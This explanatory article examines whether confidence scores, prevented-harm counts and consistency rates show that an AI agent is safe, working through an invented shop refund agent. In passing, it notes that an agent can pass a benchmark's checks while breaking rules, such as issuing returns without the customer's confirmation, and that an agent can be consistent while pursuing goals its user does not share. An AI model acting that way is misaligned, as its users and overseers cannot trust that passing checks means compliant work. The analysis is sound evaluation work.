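# Confidence Scores, Prevented-Harm Counts and Consistency Rates as Evidence of AI Safety

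## The three numbers and the claims they are used to support

Operators of artificial intelligence (AI) systems often publish summary figures to describe how safely a system behaves, and three kinds are common. A confidence score is a number a system gives to indicate how likely an output is to be right or a task is to succeed. A prevented-harm count is the number of harms that an operator credits a system or its safeguards with preventing. A consistency rate is the share of repeated or equivalent inputs on which a system gives the same answer or behaves the same way. All three have ordinary uses inside an organisation, such as deciding which cases a person should check. They are weaker evidence of safety, because each measures something narrower than safety and an operator can often raise it without making anyone safer.

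In an invented example, an online shop uses an agent, a language model that can act through software tools, to handle 1,000,000 refund requests a month. The agent reads each customer's message, looks up the order, and pays or refuses the refund. A filter checks each action before it takes effect and blocks any that it classes as harmful, such as a payment to an account that does not belong to the buyer. The operator's monthly report reads "average confidence 95%, consistency 100%, 1,899 harmful actions blocked". These figures are also invented, but real operators publish figures of each kind.

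### Confidence scores

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has relied on confidence scores for more than a decade. Employers describe workplace injuries in free text, which the Bureau converts into standard codes for the worker's occupation, the part of the body, the kind of injury and so on. Until the 2014 survey, people did all the coding. Since then a machine-learning model has proposed codes, and the Bureau accepts a proposal only if the model's confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. Human coders handle the rest. In the first year the model assigned 26% of occupation codes. For the 2021 and 2022 surveys it assigned about 92% of all codes.

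The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses other checks alongside the score. Its slides describe choosing the threshold by comparing the resulting codes with a gold standard, and recommend holding back a sample of cases for continual reassessment. For the 2020 survey, the Bureau also had human coders handle every description that mentioned "covid" or "corona", whatever its score, because the cases were new. A model trained on earlier years' injuries may well assign high confidence to wrong codes for a new disease, and a threshold would then let those mistakes through.

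Unlike the Bureau's model, which picks from a fixed list of codes, a language model writes free text, and there are several ways to get a confidence score from it. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 methods on medical consultations and sorts them into three families. The first uses token probabilities. A language model writes text in tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one, so the probabilities of the tokens in an answer can serve as a score for that answer. The second uses verbalised confidence, a score that the model outputs in words or figures when prompted. The third measures agreement among samples. The operator gives the model the same question many times and calculates the share of answers that match the most common one. In an example from *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition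 in Large Language Models* (2025), 6 of 10 samples match, so the score is 0.6.

Agreement among a model's sampled answers is a consistency rate used as a confidence score. This score can be high even when the model is wrong, because a model with a fixed misconception gives the same wrong answer every time. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes this weakness in reviewing earlier work and describes comparing answers across models as a partial remedy, since different models often make different mistakes.

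A published confidence score depends heavily on the method used to produce it, and even on how the operator applied that method. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five small, openly available language models on four question sets. They held each model's answers fixed and changed only the text that preceded an answer when they read off its token probabilities. The average score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question, and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally asked the model for its best guess and a probability. With the bare question, the average score fell below the models' actual accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. With the original prompt, it exceeded accuracy in all 20. An operator free to choose the method could therefore report the same answers as doubtful or as fairly certain.

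*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), describes a further problem with agents. Researchers developed most of these methods for single questions and answers, but an agent takes many steps, and an early mistake affects everything after it. Some of the uncertainty also lies in the tools and databases, so it cannot be found by examining the model. If the shop's order database is out of date, the refund agent may read it perfectly, report high confidence and pay the wrong person. Lin and colleagues also object that a score given at the end of a task comes too late to prevent anything, which is a fair complaint when the last step is a payment.

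### Prevented-harm counts

Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) is a typical published count. The headline figure covers 2025, when Apple says its systems also rejected 1.1 billion fraudulent attempts to create customer accounts. Later in the announcement, Apple describes the same $2.2 billion as "fraudulent transactions", without "potentially".

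Apple could observe blocks directly. A block is one occasion on which a safeguard stopped a request, an output or an action, whether or not harm would have followed. Estimating prevented harms from blocks also requires the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the safeguard had been absent or different. Some of the stopped purchases may have been honest, and a bank might have caught others. A thief who tries five stolen cards to make one purchase may be counted five times.

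A safeguard produces a false positive when it treats a harmless case as harmful, as when the filter stops a refund that the shop owes, and a false negative when it lets a harmful case through. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes the tension between these errors in moderating posts, where overly aggressive technology removes millions of innocent posts and overly lax technology misses a lightly edited copy of something it has already removed. The operator usually settles the balance by choosing a threshold. TSPA, a professional association for people who do this work, explains that the model produces a continuous score for how likely a post is to be, say, hate speech, and somebody must decide at what score to act. Lowering the threshold increases the number of blocks. Each false positive adds one to a prevented-harm count and a false negative leaves the count unchanged,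 so both kinds of error make the safeguard look better than it is.

Appeals occasionally show outsiders some of the false positives. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) that between January and June 2026 it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. About one appeal in ten succeeded, but the share of all bans that were mistaken is unknown, because appeals amounted to only 3.5% of bans and people who never appealed may have had better or worse cases than those who did.

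The same company's figures also show why a count alone is weak evidence of a trend. A year earlier, Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gave a six-month count of 690,000, about a sixteenth of the later figure. Exposure, the number of opportunities for harm (requests, actions, miles driven) over which someone counts events, may have grown, because more users lead to more bans even if nobody behaves worse. The base rate, the share of all cases in which the thing one is looking for is present, may also have changed. Detection may have improved or become stricter. The definition may have changed too, since the 2025 page gives breaches of the usage policy as the ground for enforcement and the 2026 page adds the terms of service and the policy on supported regions. The two totals are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

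The base rate also affects how many blocks are mistaken. When nearly all requests are harmless, a filter that seldom blocks a harmless request can still block more harmless requests than harmful ones.

A percentage is no better than a count if its denominator is unclear. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* states that the company blocked or removed 8.3 billion advertisements and stopped over 99% of these before anyone saw them. Elsewhere, the report and Google's accompanying post, *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before people ever see them*, apply the figure of over 99% to "policy-violating ads" in general. This second denominator also includes violating advertisements that nobody caught, so calculating the percentage requires an estimate of how many of those ran, which neither document gives.

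### Consistency rates

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency in a setting close to the refund agent's. They tested 15 models, partly on a simulated customer-service desk where the agent talks to a customer over several turns and can issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations. They discarded tasks with known grading errors, which left 26. Each agent attempted every task five times, with the setting that controls randomness at zero where the model allowed it. The team also wrote five paraphrases of each instruction and asked each agent to rate its confidence at the end of each task.

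Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt, even though the task had not changed. They tended to choose the same kinds of action across runs but in a different order. Many models had trouble when the instruction was rephrased. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

A consistency rate depends on what the tester repeats and on what counts as the same behavior. Identical requests are an easier test than paraphrases ("cancel my subscription", "end my plan"), and two runs can end in the same refund even though the agent checked the customer's identity in only one of them. On the outcome measure that Rabanser and colleagues use, an agent that fails a task five times out of five is as consistent as one that succeeds five times out of five. This is sensible for finding out how predictable an agent is, but it would mislead anyone who read the score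 as a measure of quality.

### Repeatable measurements and valid ones

A thermometer taped to the outside of a freezer may show 19 degrees every morning for a year. Statisticians would call the reading reliable because it is repeatable, but it does not show whether the food inside is frozen. The reading would also have to be valid, meaning that it measures what its users take it to measure. When the property is abstract, as safety is, the usual term is construct validity.

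Engineers call a machine reliable when it performs dependably, while statisticians call a measurement reliable when repeating it gives similar results. Rabanser and colleagues use the word in the engineers' sense. If the shop reruns its whole consistency test every month and gets 100% each time, the test is reliable in the statisticians' sense. It may also be a valid measure of sameness, but repeating it can't show whether it is a valid measure of safety.

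Validity also depends on the claim. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, distinguishes a criterion, which one can measure directly, from a construct, which one cannot. A high score in arithmetic is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator but poor evidence that it is intelligent. Under the brief's approach, a reader identifies exactly what a company is claiming and what it tested, then checks whether the two match. Some mismatch is unavoidable in much of safety measurement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that many safety metrics are proxies for the real risk, since researchers cannot, for example, carry out a biological attack to measure how much a model would help.

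### Three claims

People use the three numbers to support claims of quite different strength. The narrowest claim is that a single output is right, such as an answer about whether a particular customer is owed a refund. Confidence scores are meant to support this claim, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics needs only this claim when it decides whether to accept a code.

"The system usually works" is a claim about an average over many cases. Success rates are direct evidence about it. Consistency rates are evidence only when somebody has also checked that the repeated behaviour is correct, and average confidence scores are evidence only if the scores track success.

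The safety claim is that serious harm is rare enough for a particular use. It requires a definition of serious harm, a measure of how often it occurs over a given amount of use, and a judgement about what rate is acceptable for that use. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation example with all three, the US regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% has an excellent average but would fail such a test by a wide margin. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score for this reason. They also warn that an agent can be consistent and well calibrated (its stated confidence matches its rate of success) while pursuing goals its user does not share.

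The words "for this use" matter as much as the rest of the claim. Rabanser and colleagues judge that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it acts alone. The same refund agent could be safe enough while a clerk approves each payment but not once the shop removes the clerk, even if every figure in its monthly report stays the same.

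## What the formulas measure and what they leave out

An average confidence of 95% means little until someone compares it with the agent's success rate. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000,000 requests in a month, reports 95% confidence on each, and succeeds on 950,000. Its scores are perfectly calibrated because they match its success rate, but they are no better than chance at distinguishing successes from failures.

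### Expected calibration error

Researchers usually measure calibration, the match between stated confidence and the rate of success, with expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts the cases into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of successes, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |a − c|

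N is the total number of cases. For each bin, n is the number of cases in it, a is the share of them that succeeded, and c is their average confidence. Σ means adding up the results for all the bins. Zero is the best possible value.

All the refund agent's requests fall into one bin, where a and c are both 0.95, so its ECE is 0. But no one can use the scores to find the 50,000 failures, because failed and successful requests all have the same score of 95%.

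*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out that a weather forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated, but that more refined forecasts would better help people decide what to do. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) similarly warns that when a language model's accuracy is high, uniformly high confidence can produce a deceptively low expected calibration error (ECE).

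The ECE also depends on the number of bins. Suppose a new version of the agent reports 91% confidence on half its requests and 99% on the other half, but the requests scored 91% succeed 99% of the time and those scored 99% succeed 91% of the time. With ten equal bins, both scores fall between 90% and 100%, the errors cancel, and the ECE is 0. With twenty, the scores fall into separate bins, each with a gap of 8 percentage points, and the ECE is 0.08.

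Real scores cluster in much the same way. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's ECE on a set of exam questions differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 and 20 bins, because the model gave a few values such as 95 and 100 most of the time. The number of bins seems to matter less when calibration is very poor. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that a Llama 3 model's calibration error outside English stayed between 22.83% and 23.27% for every bin count from 10 to 25. An operator whose agent usually succeeds is more likely to be arguing about a gap of one or two points, which a change of bins could plausibly create or remove.

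Finer bins are only a partial solution because, when scores can take any value, almost no two cases share the same one, and an evaluator has to guess the success rate at a given score from nearby cases. According to *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026), no method can consistently estimate the squared version of ECE from a finite sample without some assumption about the data.

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler measure that needs no bins. This is the calibration gap, which is average confidence minus the success rate, so a positive gap indicates overconfidence. It is the only measure of calibration that a reader could calculate from the shop's average confidence, and only if the shop also published its success rate. The gap is 0 both for the agent that always reports 95% and for the version with its scores the wrong way round.

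### AUROC

Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank successes above failures. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which has a simple interpretation. Pick one success and one failure at random. The AUROC is the chance that the success has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = (W + E/2) / (S × F)

S is the number of successes and F the number of failures, so S × F is the number of ways to pair a success with a failure. W is the number of these pairs in which the success has the higher score, and E is the number in which the scores are equal. A value of 1 means that every success scored higher than every failure, and 0.5 is the value expected if scores were assigned at random.

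The refund agent's successes and failures form 47.5 billion pairs, all of them tied. Each tie counts as half, so the agent's AUROC is 0.5. Rabanser and colleagues print a formula that counts only pairs in which the success has the strictly higher score. Applied literally, that formula would give this agent an AUROC of 0.

Another agent has the same success rate but more informative scores. It reports 99% on 900,000 requests, of which 99% succeed, and 59% on the remaining 100,000, of which 59% succeed. It also has 50,000 failures and an ECE of 0, but its AUROC is about 0.88. If the shop's staff have time to check 100,000 requests a month, they can check the ones scored 59% and find 41,000 of the failures. With the agent that always reports 95%, they would have to pick at random and find about 5,000.

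AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If the more informative agent halved all its scores, its AUROC would still be 0.88, although it would report just under 50% confidence on requests that almost always succeed. As Rabanser and colleagues note, such an agent's scores can still be used to automate the most confident half of the cases and send the rest to people. They would not work for a rule like "pay without review above 95%", which needs scores that match actual success rates.

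### The Brier score and proper scoring rules

The Brier score responds to both calibration and discrimination. It is the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (p − y)²

The Brier score is the average of (p − y)² over all cases, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. For the agent that always reports 95%, each success contributes (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 and each failure contributes 0.95² = 0.9025, so the average is 0.95 × 0.0025 + 0.05 × 0.9025 = 0.0475. The more informative agent scores 0.0331, so the Brier score distinguishes two agents with the same ECE.

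The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) explains the idea as a game in which a player announces a probability, learns the outcome, and receives a penalty that depends on both. The rule is proper if announcing an honest belief gives the lowest expected penalty, and strictly proper if every other announcement gives a higher one.

A little algebra shows why the Brier score qualifies. If the true chance of success is q and the player announces r, the expected penalty is

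q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = q(1 − q) + (r − q)²

The player cannot change q(1 − q), and (r − q)² is zero only when r equals q. With a true chance of 95%, the expected penalty is 0.0475 for announcing 95% and 0.05 for announcing 100%. If the penalty were the absolute difference between p and y instead of its square, the expected penalties would be 0.095 and 0.05. A developer who used that penalty to choose between models would favour overconfidence. ECE is not a proper scoring rule either, and *JUCAL* (2026) warns that models with uninformative scores can minimise it trivially.

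Meteorologists split the Brier score into three parts, which Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, apply to language models:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error computed with squared gaps instead of absolute ones. Resolution measures how far the success rates at different scores spread around the overall rate. Uncertainty is the overall success rate times the failure rate, here 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, whatever scores the agent gives. For the agent that always reports 95%, the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.0475 = 0.0475. For the more informative agent, it is 0 − 0.0144 + 0.0475 = 0.0331. Ghosh and colleagues found this contrast in small models, where verbalised confidence had a lower ECE than agreement among samples but only half the resolution. The split is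 exact when scores take a limited set of values, as in the two-agent example, but *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) notes that it is not exact for continuous scores.

Because uncertainty depends on the task, Brier scores from different tasks are hard to compare. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and reports 25% confidence each time scores 0.1875. The best of the 15 models tested by ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored 0.103. The refund agent's 0.0475 looks much better only because refund requests are easier. A fair comparison is with a constant forecast on the same requests, which would also score 0.0475.

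A more basic limitation for safety is that y can only be 0 or 1, so ECE, AUROC and the Brier score treat a refund that is £5 short the same as a £5,000 payment to a thief. An agent could be well calibrated and rank its failures well overall while giving its highest confidence to the few that do serious harm, and none of the three scores would change much.

### Outcome consistency

The shop's monthly report also contains the line "consistency 100%". For repeated attempts at the same task, Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency:

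Outcome consistency = (1/T) Σ (2p − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, and p is now the share of attempts at a task that succeed. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

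Suppose each type of refund request is a task and all types are equally common. One agent always succeeds on 95% of types and always fails on the other 5%, perhaps those involving gift cards. Its outcome consistency is 1, so the shop could truthfully report 100% consistency. Another agent succeeds 95% of the time on every type, and its outcome consistency is (2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81. Both agents fail on 50,000 requests a month.

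Rabanser and colleagues consider failures on a fixed set of tasks easier to manage, since engineers can find those tasks and either fix the failures or keep the agent away from them. That argument is good once someone knows which tasks they are. Until then, a customer whose gift card the agent mishandles will meet the same failure on every retry, and a thief who discovers a type of request that the agent always wrongly approves can use it every time. Neither the consistency rate nor the success rate shows whether the failures are harmless.

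The formula also tends to overstate consistency when each task is attempted only a few times. With five attempts per task, as Rabanser and colleagues used, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every type of task would score about 0.85 on average instead of 0.81, and one that succeeds half the time would score 0.2 instead of 0. With a single attempt per task, every agent scores 1. Readers also need to know which version of the formula produced a figure, because Rabanser and colleagues corrected a mistake in how an earlier preprint stated the calculation.

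### pass^k

An evaluator who wants to reward only consistent success can use pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced it together with the simulated customer-service desk that Rabanser and colleagues later used. The paper contrasts it with pass@k, an older measure from code generation that gives the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several candidate programs and keep one that works, but a customer-service agent that pays the wrong person can't make up for it by paying the right one later.

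If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and its attempts are independent, the probability of k successes in a row is p to the power k. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every type of task therefore has a pass^8, the chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, of 0.95⁸, or about 0.66. An agent that always fails on 5% of task types and always succeeds on the rest has a pass^8 of 0.95, because it succeeds on all eight attempts at the other 95%.

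| Agent | Success rate | Outcome consistency | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on 95% of types, always fails on 5% | 95% | 1 | 0.95 |
| Succeeds 95% of the time on every type | 95% | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Always fails | 0% | 1 | 0 |

In practice the evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass^k from n attempts at each task, of which c succeed. Yao and colleagues use

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

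where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose the agent attempts one task ten times and succeeds nine times. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten attempts, and 9 of them avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^8 for this task is 9/45 = 0.2. It may seem more natural to raise the observed success rate to the eighth power, which gives 0.43. But that method is biased upwards. If the true success rate were 90%, so that the true pass^8 was 0.43, and an evaluator repeated the ten attempts many times, the simple method would average about 0.55 and the method of Yao and colleagues would average 0.43.

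A low pass^k can come from poor ability as well as from inconsistency. An agent that always succeeds on 66% of task types and always fails on the rest would have a pass^8 of 0.66, the same as an agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every type. *SEATauBench* (2026) separates the two by dividing the chance of succeeding on all three of three attempts by the success rate on a single attempt. This ratio is 1 for the first agent and about 0.90 for the second. It is also 1 for any other agent whose successes and failures are fixed, unless the agent always fails, in which case the ratio is undefined because the success rate is zero.

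An average over tasks also hides changes in individual tasks, as Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*. If an update to the refund agent fixes gift-card refunds but breaks foreign-currency refunds, pass^k may not change. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues therefore count the tasks that became fully reliable and those that stopped being so, and test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

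The definition of success matters even more. In *τ-bench*, an attempt succeeds if the final state of the database is correct and the agent's replies contain the required information. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could meet both conditions and still break the shop's rules, for instance by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation. An agent could therefore achieve a perfect pass^8 while breaking that rule in all eight attempts.

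### Prevented harm

The remaining figure in the monthly report is 1,899 blocked actions. To get from blocks to prevented harms, the operator needs three other quantities:

Harms prevented = attempts × share caught × chance of harm if not caught

An attempt here is an action that the filter is meant to stop, such as a payment to an account that does not belong to the buyer. In the first month the agent makes 1,000 attempts, each on a different request, and the filter catches 90% of them. Without the filter, only 10% of the attempts would have done harm, because some of the accounts belong to the buyer's family and the bank would have rejected other payments. The filter therefore prevents 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 90 harms. It misses 100 attempts, 10 of which do harm.

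The filter also blocks 0.1% of the 999,000 benign requests, which adds 999 mistaken blocks to the 900 correct ones. More than half of the 1,899 "harmful actions blocked" are therefore harmless, and the published count is about 21 times the number of harms prevented.

In the second month, thieves' attempts rise to 3,000, the filter catches only 80% of them, and everything else stays the same.

| | First month | Second month |
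|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Attempts caught | 900 | 2,400 |
| Benign requests blocked | 999 | 997 |
| Total blocks | 1,899 | 3,397 |
| Harms prevented | 90 | 240 |
| Harms done | 10 | 60 |

Even a correct count of prevented harms rises when there are more harms to prevent. Here, the number of blocks rises by 79% and the number of prevented harms by 167%. Both would look like progress in a monthly report, even though six times as many customers or payments are harmed and the filter prevents a smaller share of harms.

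The number of blocks alone does not measure how many attempts got through. Suppose there had been 9,000 attempts in the first month and the filter had caught only 10% of them. It would again have caught 900 and prevented 90 harms. If it had also blocked 991 benign requests, total blocks would have been 1,891, almost the same as before, but 810 attempts would have done harm instead of 10.

The equation also doesn't count harms avoided by removing a danger at its source. If the shop changed the agent's tools so that the agent could pay refunds only to the original payment card, attempts to pay other accounts would stop. Such harms would fall to zero, and so would the number that the filter prevented.

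### The counterfactual definition of harm

The third term in the equation, the chance of harm if not caught, is a counterfactual. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, give a formal definition for such claims. They start from the most widely accepted account in philosophy and law, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it and benefits her if she would have been worse off. They then compare the action with a specified default action:

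Harm = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U\* − U)

U measures how well off the person actually is. The symbol y\* stands for an outcome that might have followed from the default action, U\* measures how well off the person would have been in that outcome, and P(y\*) is its probability given everything that actually happened. The "max" replaces negative differences with zero, so only outcomes better than the actual one count towards harm. Benefit, the formal counterpart of prevented harm, has the same formula with U and U\* exchanged.

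Richens and colleagues illustrate the definition with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. A second cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. With no treatment as the default, the first treatment harms no one, while the second harms 10% of patients, because half of the 20% it kills would have survived untreated.

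Richens and colleagues also prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the difference in average outcome between the action and the default. Both treatments raise survival by 30 points, from 50% to 80%. The one that sometimes has no effect does this by saving 30% of patients and harming none, while the one that sometimes kills saves 40% and harms 10%. The second would therefore score higher on a count of deaths prevented.

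The same accounting applies to the shop's filter. Compared with having no filter, it benefits the people who would have suffered the 90 harms it prevented, but it harms any of the 999 customers with benign requests who were owed a refund and did not get it. A prevented-harm count includes only the benefit. The harm to each of these customers may be small, and the filter may well be worth having, but showing that requires weighing the harms it causes against those it prevents.

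Separating benefit from harm is difficult even with good data because, as Li, Wu and Shi (2026) explain in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, nobody can observe what happens to the same person under two different actions. A randomised trial shows how outcomes are distributed under each action but not how each person's two outcomes are related. For example, if outcomes follow a bell curve and a new action improves the average by one standard deviation, their formula implies that the action leaves about 24% of people worse off when a person's two outcomes are unrelated, but about 1% when their correlation is 0.9. The trial data would be the same in both cases, so Li and colleagues recommend calculating the result over a plausible range of correlations.

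The shop's problem is easier in one respect, because its filter can only stop payments and so never causes a wrongful one. The drop in wrongful payments when the filter is on therefore equals the number it prevented. The shop could estimate that drop by switching the filter off for a random sample of requests, though this would let some wrongful payments through.

None of this determines what the default should be. Richens and colleagues suggest a placebo when judging a medicine and standard clinical practice when judging a doctor's negligence. The shop has several reasonable choices. Compared with no filter, the first month's filter prevented 90 harms. Compared with last year's filter, which would have caught 85% of the attempts and let 15 harms through, it prevented 5. The shop could also compare the whole system with the clerks who handled refunds before the shop used the agent. If the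 clerks would have made 4 harmful payments in the month, the agent and its filter caused 6 more.

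## How much operation is needed to show that serious harm is rare

A system that has done no serious harm so far may be safe, or it may not have run long enough to do any. The more independent trials a clean record covers, the lower the rate of harm it can support.

### The rule of three

Suppose the shop tries its refund agent on n requests before launch and none leads to a harmful payment. If each request independently has a chance f of leading to one, the chance of a clean record is (1 − f) to the power n. The 95% upper bound on f is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

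(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When f is small, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so

f ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean test requests the bound is 0.1%, which still allows up to 1,000 harmful payments a month among the shop's 1,000,000 requests. To support a claim of less than one a month, the shop would need 3 million clean requests. A single harmful payment during the test would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

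The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which also depends on what there was reason to believe about the agent before the test.

### Road deaths and flight software

Kalra and Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles without a death by the end of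 2015. By the same rule, that record was compatible with a death rate about 210 times that of human drivers.

The 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, and so 8.8 billion miles of driving. A fleet with a lower death rate would have to drive further to reach the same precision. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the corresponding minimum for injuries is a few million miles without one.

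Engineers of flight software had met the problem much earlier. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years. The requirement is more reasonable than it looks. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), point out that if a system fails once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

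Developers fix faults as they appear, so a program's failure rate falls during testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from this decline in six experimental programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% as the first six faults were found. If the trend had continued, the program would have met the flight requirement after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing them reduces the failure rate less. In their data from a command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how bad the new one might be.

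Testing time is less of an obstacle for the refund agent than for an aircraft, because the shop can run many simulated requests at once. Running three million would be expensive but possible. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini return to their subject after 20 years and accept that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. The doubt is then about the test software and the oracle, the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. If the shop's oracle detects only half of all harmful payments, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it never detects a forged receipt, the test provides no evidence about forged receipts, however many requests pass. The simulated requests must also resemble the real ones in kind and proportion.

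### Adding evidence from before operation

These arguments concern what testing alone can show. Engineers usually know other things about a system, such as how simple its design is or whether anyone has proved parts of it correct, and they can combine this knowledge with the operating record. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini thought such combinations would help but would still fall short of the most demanding requirements. In a 2011 article, they described the shortfall as often several orders of magnitude. They also rejected a common reading of their work, that software can never be shown to fail less than once in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They argued that the limit depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

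Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine the two kinds of evidence. It starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates those probabilities as the record grows. Few experts could defend a complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less from them, perhaps a single statement of confidence, and fills in the rest as pessimistically as that statement allows. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) starts from a similar input, an expert's claim about a system, on the grounds that such claims can rarely be certain.

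In the simplest version, an expert has confidence θ that the system is free of the relevant faults and will never fail. The claim to be supported is that the failure rate is at most r. The pessimistic choice is to put all the remaining probability, 1 − θ, on a rate just above r, since that is the kind of violation most likely to survive a test unnoticed. After n clean and independent trials,

confidence in the claim = θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − r)ⁿ)

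An expert who starts out 90% sure that a system is perfect becomes 95% sure after about 0.75/r trials without a failure, a quarter of what the rule of three requires. One who starts at 50% needs about 2.9/r, almost as many as the rule of three requires, and one who starts at 10% needs 5.1/r. Perfection is a strong claim, but a weaker prior can also help. Someone who was 90% sure that a car's death rate was at most a tenth of the human rate would need about 76 million miles without a death to be 95% sure that it was no higher than the human rate, compared with RAND's 275 million.

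The reduction in required operation comes entirely from the 90% prior, and someone has to justify that number. Littlewood and Strigini observe that standards recommend stricter development practices for more critical software, but there is little evidence of how well these practices work. Nobody was collecting figures on how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. The formula also assumes that the prior does not already include the operating record, that trials are independent, that conditions stay the same and that the oracle detects every failure. If even one failure occurs, the probability of perfection falls to zero.

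High prior confidence that a language model is perfect seems hard to defend, since nobody can inspect the model and rule out a harmful output. The method is better suited to a small piece of ordinary code around the model. If the shop's payment software can send money only to the original card, an engineer might reasonably be 90% sure that it will never pay a different account, and a clean record would then add useful evidence.

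### Repeated runs of the same tasks

Both the rule of three and the Bayesian formula use the number of independent trials, which an evaluator can easily overcount. Suppose an agent attempts 26 tasks five times each without a failure, in a test the same size as the customer-service test that Rabanser and colleagues used. If the evaluator treats the attempts as 130 independent trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 2.3%. But if the agent always does the same thing when given the same task, the second to fifth attempts add no information. The evaluator then has only 26 trials, and the bound is about 11%.

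A record with no failures cannot show which bound is right, because the evaluator would need to see whether failures were bunched in a few tasks or scattered over many. The cautious choice is 11%, and even that assumes that the 26 tasks are a random sample of the tasks the agent will be given in use. Live operation leaves the same uncertainty about the bound when a few customers send most of the requests, or when one gang tries the same trick a thousand times.

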